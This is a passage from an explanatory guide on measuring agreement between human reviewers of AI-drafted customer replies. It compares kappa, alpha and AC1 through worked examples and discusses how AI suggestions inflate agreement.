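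Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the decisions split. Reviewers who guessed on every draft would reject about half of them, so reviewers who reject very few can't be guessing often. With *p* as the overall rejection rate, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when *p* is zero. For the company, it is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.226. Half of that is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

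Gwet's model also assumes that every decision that isn't a guess is correct, which is a strong assumption for a review queue. Two reviewers who confidently apply last year's refund rule aren't guessing, but they are wrong, and AC1 would still count their agreement in full.

**Bennett's S**, an older coefficient, assumes that reviewers choosing by chance would pick each option equally often. With two options, chance agreement is 0.5 and S is (0.92 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.84. Its weakness is that it depends on how many options the form offers. If the company added an "escalate" button that nobody pressed, chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise to 0.88, even though every decision stayed the same.

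| Measure | What "chance" means | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | – | 0.92 |
| Agreement on rejections | No correction | – | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each reviewer keeps their own rejection rate but ignores the drafts | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Everyone shares one rejection rate and ignores the drafts | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a correction for small samples | 0.887 | 0.29 |
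| Gwet's AC1 | Reviewers toss a coin on the drafts they are unsure of | 0.113 | 0.91 |
| Bennett's S | Reviewers choose every option equally often | 0.5 | 0.84 |

### Matching the measure to the rotation

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide for language researchers, sorts agreement measures by the type of data, the number of annotators and whether decisions can be missing. Cohen's kappa is for exactly two annotators who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators but needs the same number of decisions on every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and can be calculated when some decisions are missing.

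Cohen's kappa doesn't suit the company's table, even though it has two rows and two columns, because the "first reviewer" is A for 40 of the drafts, B for another 40, and so on. The 6% rejection rate in the margin is an average of five people's rates and doesn't describe any of them. Using the rates from the full rotation, A and D (4% and 3%) would agree by chance on 93% of drafts, and A and E (4% and 15%) on 82%, whereas the pooled rate gives 89% for both pairs.

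Cohen's kappa also depends on which reviewer goes in which column. Suppose E made 12 of the 24 rejections, as a 15% rejection rate would suggest, and an analyst lists each pair alphabetically instead of by who reviewed first, which always puts E in the second column. The two groups of 8 disagreements might become 13 and 3, and Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.291 to 0.299 although nobody had changed a decision. The change is small here, but column order shouldn't affect the result. Fleiss' kappa and alpha stay the same because they don't depend on column order.

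Researchers disagree about how serious this is when the two reviewers are fixed. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa as a measure of reliability, partly because it can be higher when reviewers reject at different rates. If all 16 disagreements in our table were cases where only the second reviewer rejected, kappa would rise to 0.31. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. In their view, Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement between the particular people who produced the data, while Scott's pi and alpha estimate it between arbitrary people doing the same job. They think analysts should choose based on which estimate they want. On either view, the company should use Fleiss' kappa or alpha, because its claim is about whoever is next in the rotation.

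If the company does want to take account of individual rates, it can work out chance agreement for each of the ten pairs from the reviewers' full records and average the results. This gives 0.886 and a coefficient of about 0.30. (James describes alpha for two annotators as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but this is a mistake. Alpha approaches Scott's pi, as the alphabetical example illustrates.)

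Fleiss' kappa works as long as each of the 200 drafts has exactly two decisions, and the pair of reviewers can change from draft to draft. If ten drafts receive a third decision, the analyst has to discard data or switch to alpha. Alpha weights the pairs of decisions on each draft so that each decision counts once. A draft with two approvals and one rejection contains three pairs, one matching and two not, and each pair gets half the weight it would have on a draft with only two decisions. A draft with a single decision is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In Krippendorff's own example, four observers could have made 48 judgments on 12 items but made only 41. One was excluded because it was the only judgment on its item, and the other 40 gave an alpha of 0.74.

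Missing decisions can distort alpha even though it can still be calculated. Suppose that second reviewers had skipped 8 of the 16 drafts on which they would have disagreed, 4 of each kind. The remaining 192 drafts would show 96% agreement and an alpha of 0.48, up from 0.29, because the sample would exclude those hard cases. The company should report how many decisions are missing and examine the drafts affected.

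| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The same two people judge every draft, and the question is about those two | Cohen's kappa |
| Pairs rotate, with the same number of decisions on every draft | Fleiss' kappa or alpha |
| Pairs rotate, and the number of decisions varies | Alpha |
| The same two people give graded scores | Weighted kappa |
| Changing reviewers give graded scores | Ordinal alpha |

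AC1 also allows more than two reviewers, so a company with rotating pairs can calculate it alongside alpha. The company can calculate agreement on rejections from the pooled counts alone, and this measure works for any design with two decisions per draft.

### Why a separate kappa for each pair doesn't work

It may seem that the company could avoid the pooling problem by calculating Cohen's kappa for A and B, then for A and C, and so on through all ten pairs. Each pair has fixed members, as Cohen's formula requires. But each pair shares only 20 drafts, and a typical reviewer rejects about one of them. These are some of the most likely outcomes:

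| What the pair did with its 20 drafts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rejected any | 100% | 100% | Undefined (0/0) |
| One reviewer rejected one, the other none | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Each rejected one, but not the same one | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Both rejected the same one | 100% | 90.5% | 1 |

A single decision can move a pair's score from 0 to 1. If one reviewer rejects one draft and the other rejects none, the pair scores 0, but the score rises to 1 if the second reviewer also rejects that draft. A pair that approves all 20 drafts gets no score, even though the two reviewers agreed on every draft.

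If every pair behaved like the pooled table, about 12% of pairs would reject no drafts, leaving kappa undefined. In another 34%, only one reviewer would reject any drafts, and kappa would be 0 however many that reviewer rejected. About four or five of every ten pairs would therefore have an undefined or zero kappa, even if there were no real differences between the pairs.

Averaging the ten figures does not fix this. The analyst would have to leave out the undefined ones, which belong to pairs with perfect agreement, and the rest would depend largely on a few chance agreements or disagreements. Artstein and Poesio recommend a single generalised coefficient rather than an average of pairwise ones. The company should calculate alpha once from all 200 drafts and, if it wants to look at individual pairs, read the drafts they disagreed on.

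### Graded scores

Some companies ask reviewers for a grade instead of a yes or no. Suppose A and C both grade the same 100 drafts as "ready", "needs edits" or "reject". A disagreement between "ready" and "needs edits" is less serious than one between "ready" and "reject", but ordinary Cohen's kappa counts both equally. The table below compares two sets of results. In each, A gave the higher grade in half of the disagreements and C in the other half.

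| | Mild disagreements | Severe disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both "ready" | 60 | 60 |
| Both "needs edits" | 10 | 20 |
| Both "reject" | 10 | 0 |
| One "ready", one "needs edits" | 20 | 0 |
| One "ready", one "reject" | 0 | 20 |
| Percent agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.63 | 0.34 |

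Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight. Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between the grades, so a one-step disagreement counts 0.5 and a two-step disagreement counts 1. With 20 mild (one-step) disagreements in 100 drafts, the average weighted disagreement is 20 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.10. A and C each grade 70% of drafts "ready", 20% "needs edits" and 10% "reject", so two people grading at those rates without reading the drafts would average 0.30. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.30, or 0.67. With 20 severe (two-step) disagreements, the observed average is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.30, or 0.33.

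Quadratic weights square the distance, so a one-step disagreement counts only 0.25. This widens the gap between the two cases, whose values become 0.77 and 0.09. Since the weights can change the result this much, the company should choose them before seeing the data.

Ordinal alpha bases the distance between two grades on how often reviewers use each grade. It adds half of the decisions at each of the two grades to all the decisions at any grade in between. Together A and C made 140 "ready" decisions, 40 "needs edits" and 20 "reject". "Ready" is 70 + 20 = 90 units from "needs edits", while "needs edits" is only 20 + 10 = 30 units from "reject". Alpha then squares these distances. This may not match the company's priorities, because the difference between editing a reply and rejecting it could matter more than the difference between sending it and correcting a comma. If so, the company can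 choose its own weights, but it should publish them.

In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, from a candidate who was a sure loser to one who was a likely winner. They made 159 of the 200 possible judgments. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but alpha was only 0.48 when the four points were treated as unrelated labels, because most of the disagreements were only one point apart. Someone comparing two companies' agreement figures would need to know which version each used.

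Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used ordinal alpha to measure agreement between changing pairs of people, much like the company's rotation. Sixteen volunteers scored how thoroughly documents reported on matters such as an AI model's bias or energy use, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Two volunteers worked separately on 390 of the scores. Alpha was 0.75 for reports that accompanied a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. The paper also reports that 333 pairs of scores matched exactly, 42 differed by one point and 15 differed by more. Large disagreements were therefore rare, which readers could not tell from the alphas alone.

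### Whole replies or single claims

The calculations so far have treated each reply as a whole. But a reply usually makes several claims, and two reviewers may reject it for different reasons. B and D would count as agreeing even if B rejected a draft because it promises a refund that the customer can't have and D rejected it because it gives the wrong address for returns.

Suppose that each of the 200 replies contains five claims, and that each rejection was due to one claim. In two of the four replies that both reviewers rejected, they objected to the same claim, and in the other two they objected to different claims. Of the 1,000 claims, both reviewers objected to 2, only the first reviewer objected to 10, only the second objected to 10, and neither objected to the other 978.

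| | By reply | By claim |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 200 | 1,000 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 98% |
| Agreement on rejections | 33% | 17% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Percent agreement has risen because there are many more uncontroversial claims than uncontroversial replies, but the reviewers' agreement about faults has halved. An organisation could raise the percent agreement it reports by cutting the text into smaller pieces.

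The unit should match the decision that the company is making a statement about. If the statement is that reviewers would release the same replies, the unit should be the whole reply, because the queue releases or blocks whole replies. Single claims are better units for finding out whether reviewers notice the same faults, or for deciding which part of the instructions to rewrite. Hayes and Krippendorff also require the units to be independent, and claims in the same reply often aren't. A draft that gets the purchase date wrong may also get the refund deadline and the amount wrong, so the 1,000 claims carry less information than 1,000 separate replies would.

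Someone also has to divide the reply into claims. "We will refund you in full within five days" could be one claim or two, and if B counts one while D counts two, their decisions can't be compared claim by claim. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* treats dividing text into units as a separate reliability problem, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers separate software for it. The simplest solution is to have one person, or a program, divide every draft before either reviewer sees it. The agreement figure then leaves out disagreements about boundaries, so the company should report that it used this method.

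When reviewers instead highlight faulty passages freely, James suggests treating one person's highlights as predictions of the other's and calculating F1, a standard measure of overlap. If B highlights 10 passages, D highlights 8, and 6 match exactly, F1 is 2 × 6/(10 + 8), or 0.67. This is the same formula as agreement on rejections, and it is convenient here because it doesn't require the number of passages both reviewers left alone, which nobody can determine. But two highlights that differ by a single word count as a complete mismatch unless the analyst allows partial overlap.

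### Calculating before anyone settles the disagreements

Customers are waiting, so the company has to decide whether to send each of the 16 disputed drafts. Those final decisions shouldn't count towards the agreement figure.

If B and D discuss a draft and then both record the agreed answer, their disagreement disappears from the data. If all the reviewers did this for all 16 drafts, every measure in this section except chance agreement would equal 1. Those values would result from the rule that disputes must end in agreement, so they wouldn't measure how often reviewers agree independently.

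Tie-breaking decisions can inflate alpha. Suppose a third reviewer decides each of the 16 disputed drafts, approving 8 and rejecting 8, and an analyst exports every decision in the system. The software raises no error, because alpha can be calculated with different numbers of decisions per draft. But only the disputed drafts have a third decision, and it always matches one of the first two, so alpha rises from 0.29 to 0.46 even though the original decisions haven't changed. The analyst should use only the two planned decisions for each draft and exclude any added because of a disagreement.

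In the study by Reuel and colleagues, volunteers rightly scored the 390 items separately before discussing their disagreements, which a lead author then settled. The researchers calculated agreement from the separate scores, so readers can still see that 57 of the pairs differed.

Discussion can also affect how reviewers judge later drafts. If the team meets after 100 double reviews and writes a new rule about late returns, reviewers will judge the next 100 drafts under different instructions. The company should calculate agreement separately for drafts reviewed before and after the meeting, since a pooled figure wouldn't show how often reviewers agreed under either set of instructions.

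## Interpreting agreement when almost every output is approved

The company's reviewers made the same decision on 92% of the 200 double-reviewed drafts, but kappa is only 0.29. ("Kappa" here can mean Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa or alpha, since all three round to 0.29.) At a hypothetical second company with a much worse AI system, reviewers reject half of what they see. They also agree on 92% of 200 drafts, but their kappa is 0.84.

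Each company has 16 disagreements in 200 drafts, but chance would produce very different numbers. At the first company, two people who each reject 6% of drafts at random would disagree on about 22.6, so 16 is not much lower than chance. At the second, two people who each reject half at random would disagree on about 100, so 16 is far lower. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreements, which gives 1 − 16/22.6 = 0.29 for the first company and 1 − 16/100 = 0.84 for the second.

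Every row of the next table has 200 drafts and 16 disagreements, eight in each direction.

| Share each reviewer rejects | Drafts both rejected | Agreement on rejections | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 32 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 12 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 6% | 4 | 33% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0 | 0% | −0.04 | 0.91 |

Percent agreement is 92% throughout. In the last row the two reviewers never rejected the same draft, and AC1 is at its highest.

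### Is the low kappa a defect or a warning?

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this behaviour a paradox in 1990. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters looked for a trait in 125 people. Both found it in 118 and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of people, but Scott's pi was −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance. Gwet thinks raters with results like these should get a high score.

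Gwet assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on sound and faulty drafts and make their mistakes independently. How often they agree then depends only on how accurate they are. Two reviewers who are each right about 95.8% of drafts will agree on 92% of them, whatever share is faulty. But their kappa will be 0.84 if half the drafts are faulty and 0.29 if 2% are. It seems unfair to rate reviewers lower because the AI system produces fewer faulty drafts.

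Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa works as intended, because it was designed to allow for high agreement becoming easier to reach as one answer becomes more common. If two raters each say yes to 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80%. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke trace the difference to AC1's figure for chance agreement, which equals the rate at which two people with the same habits would *disagree* if they answered at random. The figure therefore shrinks as one answer becomes more common, when it should grow. Gwet showed that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the "true" reliability, but they object that Gwet defined the true value using AC1's own model.

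I think Gwet wants to measure the reviewers themselves, while kappa measures their decisions in a particular queue. Both measures can be correct for the same reviewers. If four of the 200 drafts (2%) are faulty, reviewers who are 95.8% accurate will each reject nearly all four, along with about eight sound ones. About two-thirds of their rejections are therefore mistakes, despite their high accuracy.

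A more serious problem for a review queue is the assumption that reviewers judge sound and faulty drafts equally well. The company's table is just as consistent with a quite different explanation. Suppose 36 of the 200 drafts are faulty, and reviewers never reject a sound draft but notice a fault only a third of the time. Both then reject 4 drafts, each rejects 8 that the other approves, and both approve 16 faulty ones. The counts and every coefficient are the same as before, but now 16 faulty replies reach customers. Gwet acknowledges that without the assumption even percent agreement depends on how common faults are. The assumption is least plausible for reviewers who may be clicking through a queue, because someone who approves everything misjudges all the faulty drafts and none of the sound ones. The company can tell which explanation is right only by testing reviewers on drafts with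 known faults.

### Reviewers who ignore the drafts

Two cases in which neither reviewer reads the drafts are a useful test of both coefficients. In the first, each reviewer rejects a random 6% of drafts. In the second, both reviewers approve every draft.

| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's reviewers | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Each rejects 6% at random | 89% | 0 | 0.87 |
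| Both approve everything | 100% | Undefined | 1 |
| Each rejects 6%, never the same draft | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |

The last row shows the least agreement possible for two reviewers who each reject 6% of drafts, so AC1 cannot fall below 0.86 at that rejection rate. Reviewers who reject at random score 0.87 because AC1's chance correction assumes that a reviewer who guesses would reject half the drafts. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify entirely at random.

 

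When nearly all of the reviewers' matching decisions are approvals, AC1 adds little information beyond percent agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that the two values were very close in a scenario where every match was on the same answer.

A kappa clearly above zero rules out both of these empty cases, but the reviewers may still be copying each other or both rejecting any draft that looks too long. Careful reviewers can also produce a kappa near zero. If all 200 drafts were sound and two reviewers each rejected a few by mistake, they would rarely reject the same ones.

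A high AC1 rules out frequent disagreement, as percent agreement already does, but it doesn't rule out either of the empty cases. A low AC1 would be more informative because it would show that reviewers often disagreed. If kappa is undefined, the company should report it as undefined, because replacing it with 0 or 1 would suggest that the data could determine its value.

### Scientists judging peer reviews

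*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of coefficient can matter. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human-written and AI-written reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms separately. One question was whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated.

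| Who wrote the criticism | Criticisms judged twice | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure, citing the kappa paradox, and call both AC1 values "almost perfect". But they also publish enough other figures to work out the counts. For the human-written criticisms, the two scientists both answered "not correct" 11 times and disagreed 87 times. Of the 109 "not correct" verdicts they gave in total, only 22 (20%) matched the other scientist's verdict on the same criticism. For the AI-written criticisms, slightly more than half of the "not correct" verdicts matched.

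The scientists agreed much better about which AI criticisms were wrong than about which human-written ones were, but AC1 barely reflects the difference. If two scientists had each marked the same share of human-written criticisms as incorrect, but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on 83% of the criticisms and had an AC1 of 0.79.

The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Scientists were told to answer "not correct" if they had even slight doubt, and they had no training session to agree on how much doubt that meant. The AI reviewers also had to state a main point and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers wrote as they liked, so the AI reviewers' claims may have been easier to identify. The study did not test either explanation.

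The rarity of "not correct" verdicts does not by itself explain a kappa of 0.12. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), two annotators checked 250 examples in which the evidence was supposed to be too weak to settle a claim.

The two annotators flagged about 11% of examples as unsuitable, close to the 10% of human-written criticisms that the scientists marked as incorrect, but they agreed on 94.8% of examples, with a kappa of 0.74. The published figures imply that they both flagged 22 examples and disagreed about 13, so 77% of their flags had a match. Kappa can be high even when one answer is rare, if people give that answer to the same items.

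### How uncertain the company's kappa is

The company's kappa depends heavily on the four drafts that both reviewers rejected. A simple formula for its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary between samples, is:

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of drafts) / (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/200)/0.113, or 0.17. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −0.04 to 0.62.

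That interval is somewhat too wide because the formula treats chance agreement as fixed, but it is estimated from the same 200 drafts. A sample with more disagreements usually has more rejections too, which raises the disagreement expected by chance, so kappa changes less than the formula assumes.

A bootstrap allows for this. The analyst draws 200 drafts at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates kappa for the new set. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the company, it runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.54. Each draft's two decisions must stay together. If the units are claims, the analyst should draw whole replies rather than individual claims.

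Only one of the two intervals for kappa includes zero, so a more direct check is useful. If two reviewers each rejected 12 of 200 drafts at random, they would have four or more rejections in common only about three times in a thousand. The company can therefore be fairly confident that its reviewers were responding to something in the drafts, but it cannot tell whether their agreement is poor or middling.

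Bootstrapping fails when the outcome being measured never occurs in the sample. If both reviewers approved all 200 drafts, every resample would also show 100% agreement, and the interval would have zero width. Qiu and colleagues had this problem when a model scored 0 out of 54, so they used an exact method, which gave an upper limit of 6.6%. By the same method, 200 matching approvals are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 1.8%.

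Adding approved drafts does little to improve the precision of kappa unless some rejections are added too. Precision depends mostly on the number of drafts that at least one reviewer rejected, which is 20 in the company's sample. The table shows roughly how many the company would need if its reviewers kept behaving the same way.

| Width of the 95% interval | Drafts with at least one rejection | Double reviews needed |
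|---|---|---|
| About ±0.25 (now) | 20 | 200 |
| ±0.2 | 32 | 320 |
| ±0.1 | 130 | 1,300 |

Double-reviewing all 1,000 drafts would still leave an interval of about ±0.11 around kappa. If reviewers agreed more often, the estimate would require fewer rejections, perhaps 50 for an interval of ±0.1 if kappa were near 0.8.

Software may calculate these intervals incorrectly. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, included in several statistical packages, is invalid for confidence intervals. Most formulas also account for the sampling of items but not of raters, according to Gwet (2008) in *Variance estimation of nominal-scale inter-rater reliability with random selection of raters*. The company's interval applies only to reviewers A, B, C, D and E, and would be too narrow if applied to reviewers it hires later.

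### Thresholds and their basis

People often describe an agreement coefficient with a verbal label. The best-known scale for doing this is Richard Landis and Gary Koch's, from 1977. Mary McHugh proposed a stricter one for health research in 2012, and Krippendorff gives separate advice for alpha.

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | McHugh | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Fair | Minimal | Too low to use |
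| 0.45 | Moderate | Weak | Too low to use |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate | Tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Strong | Acceptable |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide. McHugh's scale squares kappa, by analogy with correlation, to get the share of the data that is reliable. Krippendorff's limits of 0.667 and 0.8 are conventions from research practice, and he advises setting the limit according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. None of these cut-offs is based on the harm that a bad customer reply can do.

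Whether reviewers meet a fixed threshold also depends on the queue. Under Gwet's assumptions, the same two people's agreement would rate as "almost perfect" in a queue where half the drafts are faulty, but only "fair" in the company's. The company's bootstrap interval runs from "slight" to "moderate". James reports a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on repeating the annotation, which would at least compare agreement under similar conditions.

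Applying these words to AC1 is worse. When each reviewer in the company's queue rejects 6% of drafts, AC1 is at least 0.86, which is labelled "almost perfect", even if the two never reject the same draft. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied the words to AC1, and many others have followed. *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a study of X-ray images, says that kappa's usual thresholds can serve as a guideline for AC1. Vach and Gerke reject the practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

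### What to report

A company that publishes an agreement figure should give readers enough to repeat the calculations above. At a minimum, that means:

- The full table of counts: 180 drafts approved by both reviewers, 4 rejected by both, and 8 rejected by only one in each direction.
- Agreement on rejections: 33%, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 9% to 56%.
- Two coefficients, with their names: alpha 0.29 and AC1 0.91. A wide gap between them warns readers that one decision is rare.
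- An interval for alpha, and the method used: 0.03 to 0.54, by bootstrap.
- How the company chose the replies and the reviewers: 40 drafts drawn at random from each reviewer's 200, with each pair of reviewers sharing 20.

*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) criticises kappa for its sensitivity to how common a trait is, but also warns against expecting too much of any summary coefficient. It recommends calculating agreement for the category of interest, which here is rejection.

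The sampling method can change every other figure on the list. To collect more rejections, the company might send all 60 rejected drafts for a second review, along with a random 140 of the 940 approved ones. If reviewers behaved as before, the second reviewer would reject about 20 of the 60 and 6 of the 140. Percent agreement would fall from 92% to 77%, agreement on rejections would rise from 33% to 47%, and alpha would rise from 0.29 to 0.32.

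This is a reasonable way to find more disagreements, as long as the second reviewers don't know which drafts were rejected. But each of the 140 approved drafts then represents about 6.7 drafts in the queue, so the analyst has to count it that many times, which brings the figures back to about 92%, 33% and 0.29. A reader who sees only "77% agreement" or "92% agreement" can't tell which of the two samples it came from.

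## Agreement caused by shared AI suggestions

Chance-corrected coefficients don't correct for agreement that arises because both reviewers saw the same answer first. Suppose the company adds a second AI system that checks each draft and displays an AI suggestion, meaning a verdict or label such as "approve" or "reject", before the reviewer decides. If B and D both tend to click whatever it recommends, their decisions will match more often, even though neither judges the drafts any better than before.

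### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

The company's reviewers had a kappa of 0.29 without suggestions. Suppose each reviewer now adopts the checker's suggestion on a share *s* of drafts and judges the rest as before. Suppose also that the checker rejects drafts at the same 6% rate as the reviewers, and that B's choice of when to follow it is unrelated to D's.

If the checker agrees with each reviewer as well as the reviewers agree with each other, kappa becomes *s*² + (1 − *s*²) × 0.29, because B and D always match on the drafts where both follow the checker and match as well as they used to on the others. If the checker instead flags drafts at random, kappa becomes *s*² + (1 − *s*)² × 0.29, because when only one reviewer follows it, the two match only by chance.

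| Share of drafts on which each reviewer follows the checker | Kappa, checker as good as a colleague | Kappa, checker flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the random checker, kappa can reach 0.65 while each reviewer is judging only one draft in five. Kappa falls slightly at first, because a useless suggestion that sways only one of the two reviewers creates a disagreement. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) warn of both spurious agreement and spurious disagreement in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Real reviewers probably follow suggestions more on difficult drafts, so most of the false agreement would occur where a second opinion is most useful.

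Anchoring and automation bias could both produce this agreement. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 in people's numerical estimates. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. A colleague's visible decision can anchor a reviewer just as a model's can, but automation bias requires the reviewer to believe that a machine supplied the answer. Hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided addresses both tendencies, while hiding only the fact that it came from an AI system would leave the anchor in place.

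### Labels that move towards the model

This problem long predates chatbots. Researchers building reference data for language software often had a program label the text and then paid people to correct it. In a 1993 experiment for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, annotators agreed on the word class of 92.8% of words when they labelled from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The Treebank's builders concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate.

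Berzak and colleagues tested that conclusion with five trained students and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch and a second corrected the result. A third student corrected the output of Turbo, a program that works out grammatical structure (a parser), and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The students who made corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting sets of reference labels, using the percentage of words that a parser linked and labelled correctly.

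| Where the reference labels started | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| With a person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| With Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| With RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human-based labels, but each beat the other on labels made by correcting its own output. Both also scored higher on labels made by correcting the other parser's output than on the human-based labels, so the corrections had left in mistakes that both parsers made.

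The fifth student then judged the places where the sets differed, without knowing which was which. Judges preferred the labels that had started with a person in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference rose to 74% to 85% when a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers had produced. When both parsers had produced the same label, the judges were nearly indifferent, at 52% to 58%. The 1993 experiment had found better quality along with higher agreement, but no second person had corrected its from-scratch labels, a step this study added.

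Modern language models can have a larger effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people annotated each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, one as plain text, one as text labelled as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form.

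In the control group, a majority of the five workers chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When suggestions were on the screen, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them across all three formats, so telling people the suggestions came from an AI system made little difference. The share of suggested themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the answers were already highlighted. Suggestions did not save time, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

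Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each group's majority labels, treating those labels as correct. Its average F1, a measure of overlap, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. For one theme, health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. A company that scores its AI system against decisions people made while looking at that system's suggestions will overestimate the system's performance in the same way.

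The experiment does not show that the labels got worse, because the themes were subjective, unassisted workers agreed with one another only poorly to moderately, and some of them may have missed themes that were in the suggestions. But the change was large enough to affect conclusions. By majority vote, unassisted workers found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotes, while assisted workers found it in 19. An analyst with only the assisted labels would see workers agreeing that this motive was common, and could not tell that their agreement depended on the suggestions.

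### Which disagreements disappear

A rise in agreement may be harmless if only trivial disagreements disappear. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tried to separate trivial disagreements from important ones. Their 18 annotators watched ambiguous surveillance-style videos, marked when each event began and ended, said what it was, and classed it as normal or abnormal. Each person annotated five videos with a model's suggestions and five without, giving 180 sessions over 30 videos.

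Pairs of annotators had an average consistency of 0.67 with AI suggestions and 0.62 without them, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 means identical annotations. Most of the change seems to have been in timing. With suggestions, the spread in annotators' start times for the same event fell by about a quarter, and the spread in end times fell by about two-fifths. The entropy of event labels, which is higher when people use more labels more evenly, hardly changed, from 1.18 without suggestions to 1.17 with them. The entropy of normal and abnormal verdicts fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

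The software also recorded what people did with the suggestions. They accepted only 24% of suggested events unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half, so they were not simply approving whatever was suggested. But they never deleted a suggested event. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that people who edit a suggestion heavily may still be working within a structure they would not have chosen themselves, and describe the study as a pilot too small to rule out subtle shifts in how people interpreted the videos.

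The company could make the same distinction. It matters little if suggestions lead reviewers to agree about commas and greetings, but the company should find out why if reviewers stop disagreeing about whether customers are entitled to refunds. One overall kappa cannot separate these cases, so the form should record a reason for each rejection.

### Errors that reviewers leave in place

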